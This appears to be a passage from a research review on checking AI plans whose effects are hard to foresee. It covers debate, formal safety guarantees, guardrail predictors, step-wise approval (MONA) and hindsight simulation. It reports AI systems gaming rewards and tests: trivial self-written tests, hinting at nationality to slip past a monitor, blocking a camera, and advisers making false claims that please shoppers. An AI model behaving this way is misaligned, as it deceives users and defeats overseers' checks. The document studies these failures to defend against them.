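If Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim, even if it is true. The guarantee for honest provers also requires that Alice can answer the smaller claims correctly, and both guarantees rely on people's judgements at the end of the debate. Nobody can meet these conditions for an opaque step, so the method would reject both good and bad medicines until someone ran trials that made the step less opaque. This is a safe way to fail, but the evaluator still can't tell which medicines are good.

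The mathematics is also quite new. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using a different definition of stability.

### Experiments with judges

Debate seems to help people judge facts about the world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy on questions about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

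*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger improvement on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser made no significant difference. The starting figure is low because the researchers had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, the judges did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

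When people instead answered a different question about the same topic after the debate, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study included only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average rhetorical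 trick may have less effect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. The study used programming and logic problems, on which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it makes sense that a critic that knows no more than the judge would have little to offer.

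A judge's mistakes matter more during training, because the AI system can learn to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Rewarding the model for answers known to be correct gave 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit, because the judge favored longer critiques. Without the limit, the critiques kept growing until the critic won almost every debate.

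The researchers could score all these judgements because they already knew the answers. None of the experiments asked judges to predict what a plan would do. The results on COVID-19 and aircraft are encouraging for the parts of a forecast that rest on existing knowledge, which a well-informed debater can point out to the judge. When a step is opaque, the critic would probably lack the advantage that Elasky and colleagues found necessary, and the judge could not check its claims.

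Supporters of debate don't expect it to catch everything either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate will not sabotage its company's work. One of the argument's four main claims is that the assistant works in a setting that can tolerate some errors. Experiments fit this claim because a company can repeat any that look suspicious, but releasing a microbe doesn't because the company can't undo it.

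### Proving that a plan is safe

Some researchers want stronger assurance than a debate or a test can give. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They propose to equip AI systems with a quantitative guarantee that has three components:

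- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For the new medicine, the specification might require that at most 1% of patients suffer lasting heart damage. The world model would describe how the protein folds, what it binds and how the body responds. Suppose the verifier proves that the rate of damage in this model is at most 0.4%. If the real protein also binds to something in the heart that the model leaves out, the true rate could be 10% even though the proof is correct, because the proof applies only to the model.

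If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability of different outcomes, the guarantee for real patients becomes:

P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + δ

The verifier can calculate the first term on the right. But, as with the simulation lemma, nobody knows δ when the chain contains an opaque step.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every possible effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. A cautious model might allow a 20% chance that the protein binds to something unknown in the heart, and a 50% chance that this causes damage. The limit on the risk from this route alone is then 10%, and the verifier can no longer certify the medicine. To get the limit below 1%, developers need evidence from patients. If 300 people take the medicine and none suffers heart damage, developers can be 95% confident that the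 rate is below 1%, at least for damage that appears during the trial. With 18 people, the number in the first trial of GB-5267, the same result would let them be confident only that the rate is below about 15%.

Most of the assurance in this example comes from the trial. The proof can still be useful because it shows exactly which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and so which experiments are worth running.

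Sceptics can object that this moves the hard part of the problem into the model and the specification. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. The specification is also hard to write, because someone would have to define harm and causation precisely. Wentworth used the example of an imaginary refrigerator to show how difficult it is to state formally what even one buyer wants.

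Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define, and suggest using several specifications or several world models at once. They argue that tests depend on assumptions too. A self-driving car's record of a million miles without an accident is weaker evidence of its future safety if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. They cite bridge-building as a precedent for their approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

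The precedent is fair for machines and software. But engineers could build that theory because steel and stone behave much the same from one bridge to the next, and because many bridges had already failed. A café's rivals may respond to the price cut once they hear about it, and a new kind of medicine has no record of failures to learn from. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents keep improving a formally analysable model as they interact with the world, so that they can measure and correct its errors. This would help with steps that an agent can easily repeat many times.

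Safeguarded AI, the best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice, has changed direction. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, and Dalrymple led it for almost three years. One part was supposed to develop a general-purpose way for AI systems to produce work with safety guarantees, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists it as cancelled. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that it made more sense to give them better mathematical tools than to pay for specialised systems.

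Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in 2026, and the programme is now turning towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics (ARIA, 2026). ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty with modelling the world. Still, software and microchips are unusually promising places to start, because people designed them and can write down much of how they are supposed to work.

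### A predictor that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checker called *Scientist AI*, which would work with probabilities and wouldn't need a complete model of the world. It would develop theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions, while tracking its uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

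Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. A misleading description could help a planner that predicts the effects of displaying its plans, but it would not help a predictor trained only to be accurate. Developers would still have to make sure that their training produced such a predictor.

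The estimate depends on how the guardrail treats competing theories. Suppose it has three theories about the new medicine:

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Risk of serious harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The protein binds only its target | 70% | 0.1% |
| The protein also binds weakly to heart muscle | 25% | 2% |
| The immune system attacks the protein after some years | 5% | 30% |

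The average risk, weighted by the probabilities of the theories, is about 2.1%. With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail would let the medicine through. Bengio and other researchers have also studied a more cautious rule, which takes the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible:

maximum of P(harm | action, theory) over all plausible theories

This gives 30%, so the guardrail would block the medicine. If the right theory is among the plausible ones, the true risk cannot be higher than this figure. But somebody has to decide which theories count as plausible. If the guardrail ignores theories with a probability below 10%, the figure drops to 2% and the medicine passes. A stricter rule also blocks more good plans, as with the pessimistic estimates described earlier.

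The guardrail could handle some opaque steps. If existing data fit several theories about what the protein does in the body, it would report that their predictions differ, and the evaluator could look for an experiment to distinguish between them. In the table, a one-year trial might rule out binding to heart muscle but would provide little evidence about an immune reaction that takes years to develop. The cautious figure would therefore stay at 30% until someone had waited long enough to see whether the reaction occurred or had found an early sign of it.

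The problem is more serious if the right theory is not on the list. Before anyone knew that the gas in air conditioners could damage the ozone layer, a guardrail might have compared many theories about leaks and fires and found that they all predicted little harm. Its limit on the risk would have been wrong, and its calculations would not have revealed the error. A guardrail could set aside some probability for theories that nobody has thought of, but it would have no data for estimating how much harm they predict.

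An agent can also search for plans that the guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits a thousand different harmful plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. As with model exploitation, this can happen without any harmful intent. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and by examining the agent after a long run of rejections.

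## Rewarding steps that look sensible instead of results

Supervisors, debaters and guardrails examine plans after training has shaped what the AI system proposes, but developers can also change the training. A system rewarded for results learns to repeat whatever led to good measurements, including methods that nobody would have approved beforehand. Some researchers therefore want to reward each step only for how sensible it looks in advance, regardless of the results.

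### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed an early version in 2014, the *approval-directed agent*. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such an agent manages the café chain and predicts that an odd-looking change of suppliers would raise profits. If it expects the owner to rate the change poorly even after long thought, it does something else. A goal-directed agent, which picks whatever it expects to raise profits most, would make the change.

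The agent's decisions can therefore be no better than the overseer's judgement of them. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm than they would in an agent pursuing a goal. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, may have a reason to hide the mistake, because people who found it would change the goal. Christiano hoped to start with simple agents and human overseers, and to improve both together.

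The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under its truck, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0 and a collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the agent takes the detour.

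### The case for supervising the process

In the 2022 Ought essay that contrasts an outcome-based business adviser with a process-based one, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun point out that people often trust a result because of how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one like it, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. To get similar confidence in an AI system, developers would break a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. For example, a system asked whether someone should take iron supplements would search for studies, check each one for relevance and bias, and summarise those that passed.

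Rewarding steps that look sensible would make training possible where nobody can collect enough results, and it would remove the reward for corrupting the measurements. But someone has to know how to divide the task. The telescope's engineers had designed its parts, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for the human body.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a compromise in which the business adviser considers only actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and uses predicted long-term results to choose between those that look about equally good. Prediction errors can then do less damage, somewhat as in a quantilizer, because a wildly overrated plan is considered only if it also looks good to the supervisor.

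Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that developers would not keep to such arrangements. Suppose the adviser has one component that forecasts demand and another that sets prices. If developers adjust both together to raise profits, the first may start to produce whatever numbers lead the second to profitable prices, and people can no longer read those numbers as forecasts. They hoped that a process-based system might reject such changes to itself. A commenter doubted this, because the system's maintainers would still be under strong pressure to optimise it for results.

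### Steps and answers in mathematics

Researchers made early comparisons of the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, because people can label each step of a solution and a program can check the answer. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school-level word problems. Feedback on answers and feedback on steps led to similar rates of wrong answers, but the researchers needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to keep the reasoning sound as well. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

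These experiments are dated, because their models were far weaker than those that produced the proofs of 2026. Theory has also weakened one argument for step labels, which is that learning from verdicts on whole solutions should take vastly more examples because a verdict doesn't show which step was wrong. In 2025 Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved that if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, the number of extra examples grows at most as a fixed power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

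The proof assumes that both kinds of feedback measure the same thing. It therefore supports training on results when a program can check the answer, but it does not cover cases like a medicine that does well in a one-year trial and harms patients in the third year.

Developers disclose little about how they train their leading systems, but what they have published suggests that they mostly reward results wherever a program can check them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and that it had little success with scoring individual steps. The same month, Farquhar and colleagues noted that developers were increasingly training language models with reinforcement learning over many steps.

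Scoring the steps is not enough to keep results out of training, because ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step that scores slightly worse now if it makes a much higher score possible later. The system learns a process that looks acceptable and also gets a high final score, as a well-disguised trick would.

### Small steps, or no feedback from the world

The term "process-based" covers two different safeguards, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He wrote it after a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AI in 2012 and later took up process-based supervision.

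In Ought's version, developers keep each step small enough for people to understand. Karnofsky's version allows a system to think for five hours in ways that nobody can follow, as long as it has no access to the internet or to people during that time. The system then proposes an action, such as sending a particular email. Evaluators judge a sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Training uses each judgement to adjust only the thinking that led to that proposal, so nothing that happens after the email is sent affects the training.

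Karnofsky's version targets failures that develop gradually. Suppose a system that negotiates with suppliers occasionally misleads one of them slightly and gets a better price. Training on prices would reinforce this behaviour, and over time the system might mislead people more boldly and skilfully without anyone noticing. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version would prevent this.

He also stresses how strange the resulting system would be. It would resemble an employee who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press "Send" and that their boss will then judge the email. Unlike even the laziest real employee, who knows there will be a meeting next week, this employee would care about the email's effects only because the boss might foresee them.

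An AI system that designs medicines could satisfy Karnofsky's version even if nobody understood its designs. Evaluators would only have to keep trial results out of its training. Ought's version would exclude many designs because it would require evaluators to understand the reasons for each design choice.

### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues turned the second idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

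r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ to r_T are the rewards for later steps, and γ is the discount factor. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds one term:

r₀ + A₀

A₀ is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much this step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the evaluator understands why each step is useful.

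MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. It does not address *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action earns a high reward. The researchers expect single-step hacking to be easier to detect, because a system with many steps available can interfere with later evaluations or reach situations that people don't understand.

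They also used causal influence diagrams, like those in the theorem about eliciting latent knowledge, to prove which quantities each kind of training gives a system an incentive to control. A system has an incentive to control a quantity if the diagram contains a path of arrows from its decision through that quantity to a term in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from the current action through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result to r₀ and A₀, because the objective includes nothing later.

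So the system gains nothing from preparing a trick that succeeds later, even if it knows how. But it still gains from higher approval now, so it has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, so a system could still carry out a multi-step trick for some other reason, such as a habit from earlier training.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

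In the first of the three experiments, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned reward according to the share of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code, so writing slightly worse tests reduced the total reward little if they made the code easier to write.

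Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using different random seeds and the same rewards. Ordinary training led to higher measured reward but worse code, judged by separate tests not shown to the model. On one problem, which was to write a program that sorts a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote ten identical tests using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA got less measured reward, but its program sorted the list, and it did better on the separate tests overall.

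Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) in *43*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the model scoring the tests probably preferred more thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Filan pointed out that if trivial and thorough tests had earned equal approval, MONA would have given Gemini no reason to prefer thorough ones, and what it learned would have depended on which kind it tended to write at the start. Lindner agreed that nobody had run that version of the experiment, but argued that a human evaluator would also find ten copies of the same test odd.

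In the second experiment, the same model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using its own summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs with each method, MONA's models came close to this limit. Models given ordinary training exceeded it because they learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor hardly ever penalised.

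The third experiment used a simulated agent instead of a language model. The agent could push two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. Each box earned 1 point and each move took away 0.01. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. If pushing in one box without blocking the camera takes 5 moves, the agent earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 15, it earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The researchers' own scoring, which the agent did not receive, subtracted a point for the second box.

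Here Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best behaviour exactly and vary the agent's horizon, meaning how many steps ahead it optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera. They calculated approval from how valuable each position was for an agent that behaved as intended, then added random errors to imitate a poor evaluator. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon at which it did well without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead, but a developer would not normally know how many steps the shortest trick took.

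The researchers also tried each method ten times with a neural network and found the same contrast. MONA even corrected a network that had already learned to block the camera, which suggests that the method does more than make the trick hard to discover by chance.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two AI systems bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The systems tried several ways of coordinating but went back to ordinary bidding, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents such coordination.

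All of these settings are small, and the researchers designed them so that a trick would be rewarded. They provide good evidence that removing later rewards removes this incentive, but much less evidence about whether approval can guide a system through a long and unfamiliar task.

### When the results come back through the approval

An evaluator might try to improve the approval by checking where a step leads. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The reward hacking returned, even though the model being trained still optimised only one step at a time. It learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to the profitable answer.

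The current step again earned reward for its effect on the final score, although the score now arrived under the name of approval. At the extreme, A₀ could equal the total reward that the best possible strategy would go on to collect. The one-step objective would then pick the same actions as ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same tricks. MONA's protection therefore depends on where the approval comes from. The researchers rank six sources, from the safest to the least safe:

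| How someone arrives at the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | The system learns only plans that the evaluator could complete |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the step will be if the AI system continues | The evaluator may misjudge the step |
| A prediction market or a research team makes the prediction | Forecasters may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
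| The evaluator finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The system may nudge the evaluator into completing a trick unawares |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The AI system finishes the task in the real world | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. Training on simulated hindsight, in which evaluators see simulated results before they judge, loses some of this protection but makes the judgements better informed.

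In the interview, Filan concluded that evaluators are most at risk when they correctly predict a good-looking result but cannot tell how the system will bring it about. An evaluator who does not foresee that a trick will lead to a high score has no reason to approve its first step, and one who foresees both the trick and the score will reject it. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to predict the result but not the method, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market. Filan's other example was an AI system that sets up a company to pursue some target. The evaluator can be confident that the company will reach the target but unable to predict that it will do something harmful on the way.

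A statistical model might reliably predict that a protein will do well in a one-year trial without anyone knowing why. Evaluators who base their approval on that forecast would reward designs for good trial results, however the designs achieve them. But if evaluators ignore every forecast they can't explain, they lose some of their best information.

Richard Ngo raised a related objection in 2020, before MONA existed. He imagined an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time, while an evaluator judges each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the imagined book contains propaganda that persuades the evaluator, they approve the first paragraph, and training reinforces the plan. Ngo thought this problem would be hard to avoid, because an evaluator who supervises building a rocket one part at a time has to foresee which bolts it will need months later, and anyone who can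 foresee that much detail can probably also foresee the propaganda and be persuaded by it. Lindner answered that such a system might earn the highest possible approval, but that training is unlikely to find it step by step.

### What approval costs

Move 37 is the standard example of what such training might lose. In the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because nobody would have approved it. Losing such moves has no upside in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. In other settings, an incomprehensible plan might be brilliant, or it might score well only because it exploits an error in the reward.

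Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators soon began to see its point. Other AI moves make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea but said Google DeepMind probably should not retrain AlphaGo this way yet.

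Lindner is optimistic because he often recognises a good research proposal he would not have thought of himself. A theorem in the MONA paper partly supports him. If the approval for each action equals the expected reward from taking that action and then letting an expert continue, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert. The theorem assumes the evaluator can calculate this expected reward correctly, which nobody can do for an action with opaque consequences.

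Byrnes expects that training a powerful AI system by rewarding steps that look sensible would limit it so much that it might achieve nothing significant. He imagines a system that, while designing an aeroplane, proposes asking the bolt supplier how hot the steel gets during tempering. This may be exactly the right question, but to reward it properly, an evaluator would have to prefer it to perhaps a million similar questions that would not advance the design. The evaluator might have to redo much of the project to tell which question is useful.

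Steps that gather information are also hard to reward correctly. Suppose the system's plan includes buying the official laser safety standard for $225 to resolve its stated uncertainty about a rule. The purchase is worthwhile if the system really is uncertain, but the evaluator cannot see whether it is. Training can reward only the purchases that look useful to the evaluator, which may not be the ones the system needs.

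Keeping results out of training also means that training can't correct for the evaluators' mistakes. Suppose the evaluators of new medicines consistently overrate proteins that bind tightly. A system trained on outcomes would eventually learn from failed trials to propose something else, while a system trained on approval would keep proposing these proteins until the evaluators changed their minds. The evaluators can change their minds after reading the trial results, but they have to work out which design choice caused the failure.

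Farquhar and colleagues advise developers of current systems to look harder for reward hacking and correct it rather than use MONA, which they would keep for systems whose reward hacking people could not detect. They make an exception for safety properties so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### A single misleading step

The programming experiment also produced tricks that needed only one step. A model could write sensible tests and then, instead of solving the problem, write code that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this. The researchers discouraged it with the penalty for long programs, which worked because they knew what the trick looked like.

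Rewarding a system for approval leads it to search for its evaluators' mistakes, just as picking the best-looking of many plans does. Byrnes expects the system's explanations to become gradually more persuasive, and eventually false wherever evaluators cannot check them. He considers this much less dangerous than a system that learns to manipulate people into helping it escape. He seems right about the risk of losing control of an AI system, but a false explanation of a medicine's safety could still kill patients.

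Developers could instead try to give a system good aims of its own, so that it would avoid the evaluator's mistakes rather than exploit them. But they would need feedback to instil those aims, and errors in that feedback could instil the wrong ones. Nobody has shown that this is easier than improving the evaluator.

A system could also develop long-term planning even if training never rewards it directly. If the system thinks for hours before each proposal, training rewards it for setting itself goals, inventing strategies and predicting how evaluators will react. Evaluators care about the future, so they may favor proposals from a system that cares about it too. Byrnes argues that training would then strengthen the system's longer-term preferences as long as they matched what evaluators approved. In an unfamiliar situation the two might diverge, and the system's next proposal could be the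 first step in a plan of its own. He thinks that limiting the system to very short periods of thought would make this unlikely but would also prevent it from doing much useful work.

Smaller steps reduce the risk of a harmful action only if no single step can do serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps well below the size at which one could do serious damage, and acknowledge that this may be a severe constraint for very capable systems. For the new medicine, the AI system's last step is to hand over a DNA sequence. Developers can divide the earlier design work into hundreds of small decisions and have an expert approve each one. The protein's effects on the heart come after all of these decisions, so the experts still have to predict them from what they know about the body.

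## Showing evaluators simulated results before they judge

Experts who approve a design step by step still have to predict where each step leads. Liang and colleagues propose *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* so that evaluators don't have to make such predictions. After an AI system gives advice, a world model simulates what the user does with it and how that turns out. The evaluator sees the simulated result before judging the advice.

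They object to ordinary feedback because people usually give it too early. Someone who rates a shopping adviser at the end of a conversation has not used the product yet, so training on such ratings rewards the adviser for raising false hopes. The adviser can take advantage of what users don't yet know about the future, much as the software assistant that hid its error messages took advantage of what they couldn't see of its past actions.

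### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s stand for the facts that will decide how things turn out, such as which televisions have which features. Let z stand for what the user believes after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility the user can expect if the facts are s and they act on those beliefs. The *foresight value* of the conversation is the utility the user expects:

Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

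Here b(s | z) is the probability the user gives to s. The *hindsight value* replaces the user's probabilities with those of a world model, P(s):

Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

The user's beliefs still appear in U(s, z), as they should, because a false claim can change what the user buys. But these beliefs no longer affect how likely the purchase is to work out.

Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 10% chance that the cheapest one has it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the adviser reports the 10% chance, the user buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the adviser claims that the cheapest television has 8K, the user becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value, calculated from the user's belief, is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The hindsight value, calculated from the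 actual 10% chance, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training on foresight value therefore rewards the misleading claim rather than penalising it, as training on hindsight value would.

The method works only if P(s) does not depend on what the AI system told the user. When a language model serves as the world model, developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulation prompt. The AI system then gains nothing by exaggerating, because exaggerating does not improve the simulated television.

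Liang and colleagues stress that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate. In the example, a world model that gave the television a 30% chance of having 8K would put the value of the false claim at −0.4. But one that gave it a 60% chance would put the value at 0.2, so the false claim would be rewarded. Because the world model is independent of the adviser, the adviser can't influence its mistakes, but those mistakes can still make bad advice look good.

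### The shopping adviser

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who each wanted a product with a particular feature, at the lowest possible price. It could see a table of the features of three products, and the customers could not. Liang and colleagues measured each customer's true utility on a scale from −1 to 1:

- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
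- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

The advisers were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in which the larger model chose the better of two conversations. With ordinary feedback, it chose right after the conversations, while with simulated hindsight it was first shown whether the product the customer bought had the required feature.

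As training on ordinary feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. With simulated hindsight, both rose. These are the final averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight from the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

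Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed. Nearly all of them were delighted with the service. Hindsight removed most of this harm even when the weaker model simulated the outcomes, though an average of 0.18 is not much better than the score for buying nothing.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Ordinary feedback raised immediate satisfaction but lowered true utility, while simulated hindsight raised utility substantially. Training the model only on shopping also affected its performance on other tests. Its average score on tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with simulated hindsight and fell to 0.43 with ordinary feedback.

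Evaluators can miss bad advice if the simulation shows only the result of following it. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the adviser trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learns only that this dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to penalise the adviser. They would also need to know about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues tested a fuller version, *oracle hindsight*, that reveals everything. In a shop, this means also giving the evaluator the details of the products the customer didn't buy. For most plans, it would mean simulating every alternative as well.

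### Tests with people

Language models had played both the customers and the evaluators in training, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of one of the trained models. Half used a Llama-3-8B trained on ordinary feedback, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. They asked about features and prices, decided what to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

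| | Ordinary feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the misleading adviser as highly as the better one, which is a problem for anyone who relies on immediate ratings. The purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about decisions with effects that last for years. In another check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the majority preference matched the language model's choice in all ten. The simulated customers were therefore reasonable substitutes for real ones, at least in simple shopping.

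In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how training on ordinary feedback had changed these models. They looked at what the adviser claimed about the cheapest product, where honesty was most likely to disappoint the customer. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the required feature in 11.8% of the cases where the table showed it did not, and in 20.9% of the cases where the table had no information. After training, it made the claim in 67.9% and 84.5% of those cases, respectively.

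The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. After training, these beliefs still matched the table much better than the model's claims did, so the model did not seem to have become confused about the products. Training had mostly weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told customers. The misleading but literally true statements also became more harmful. A conversation containing one was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

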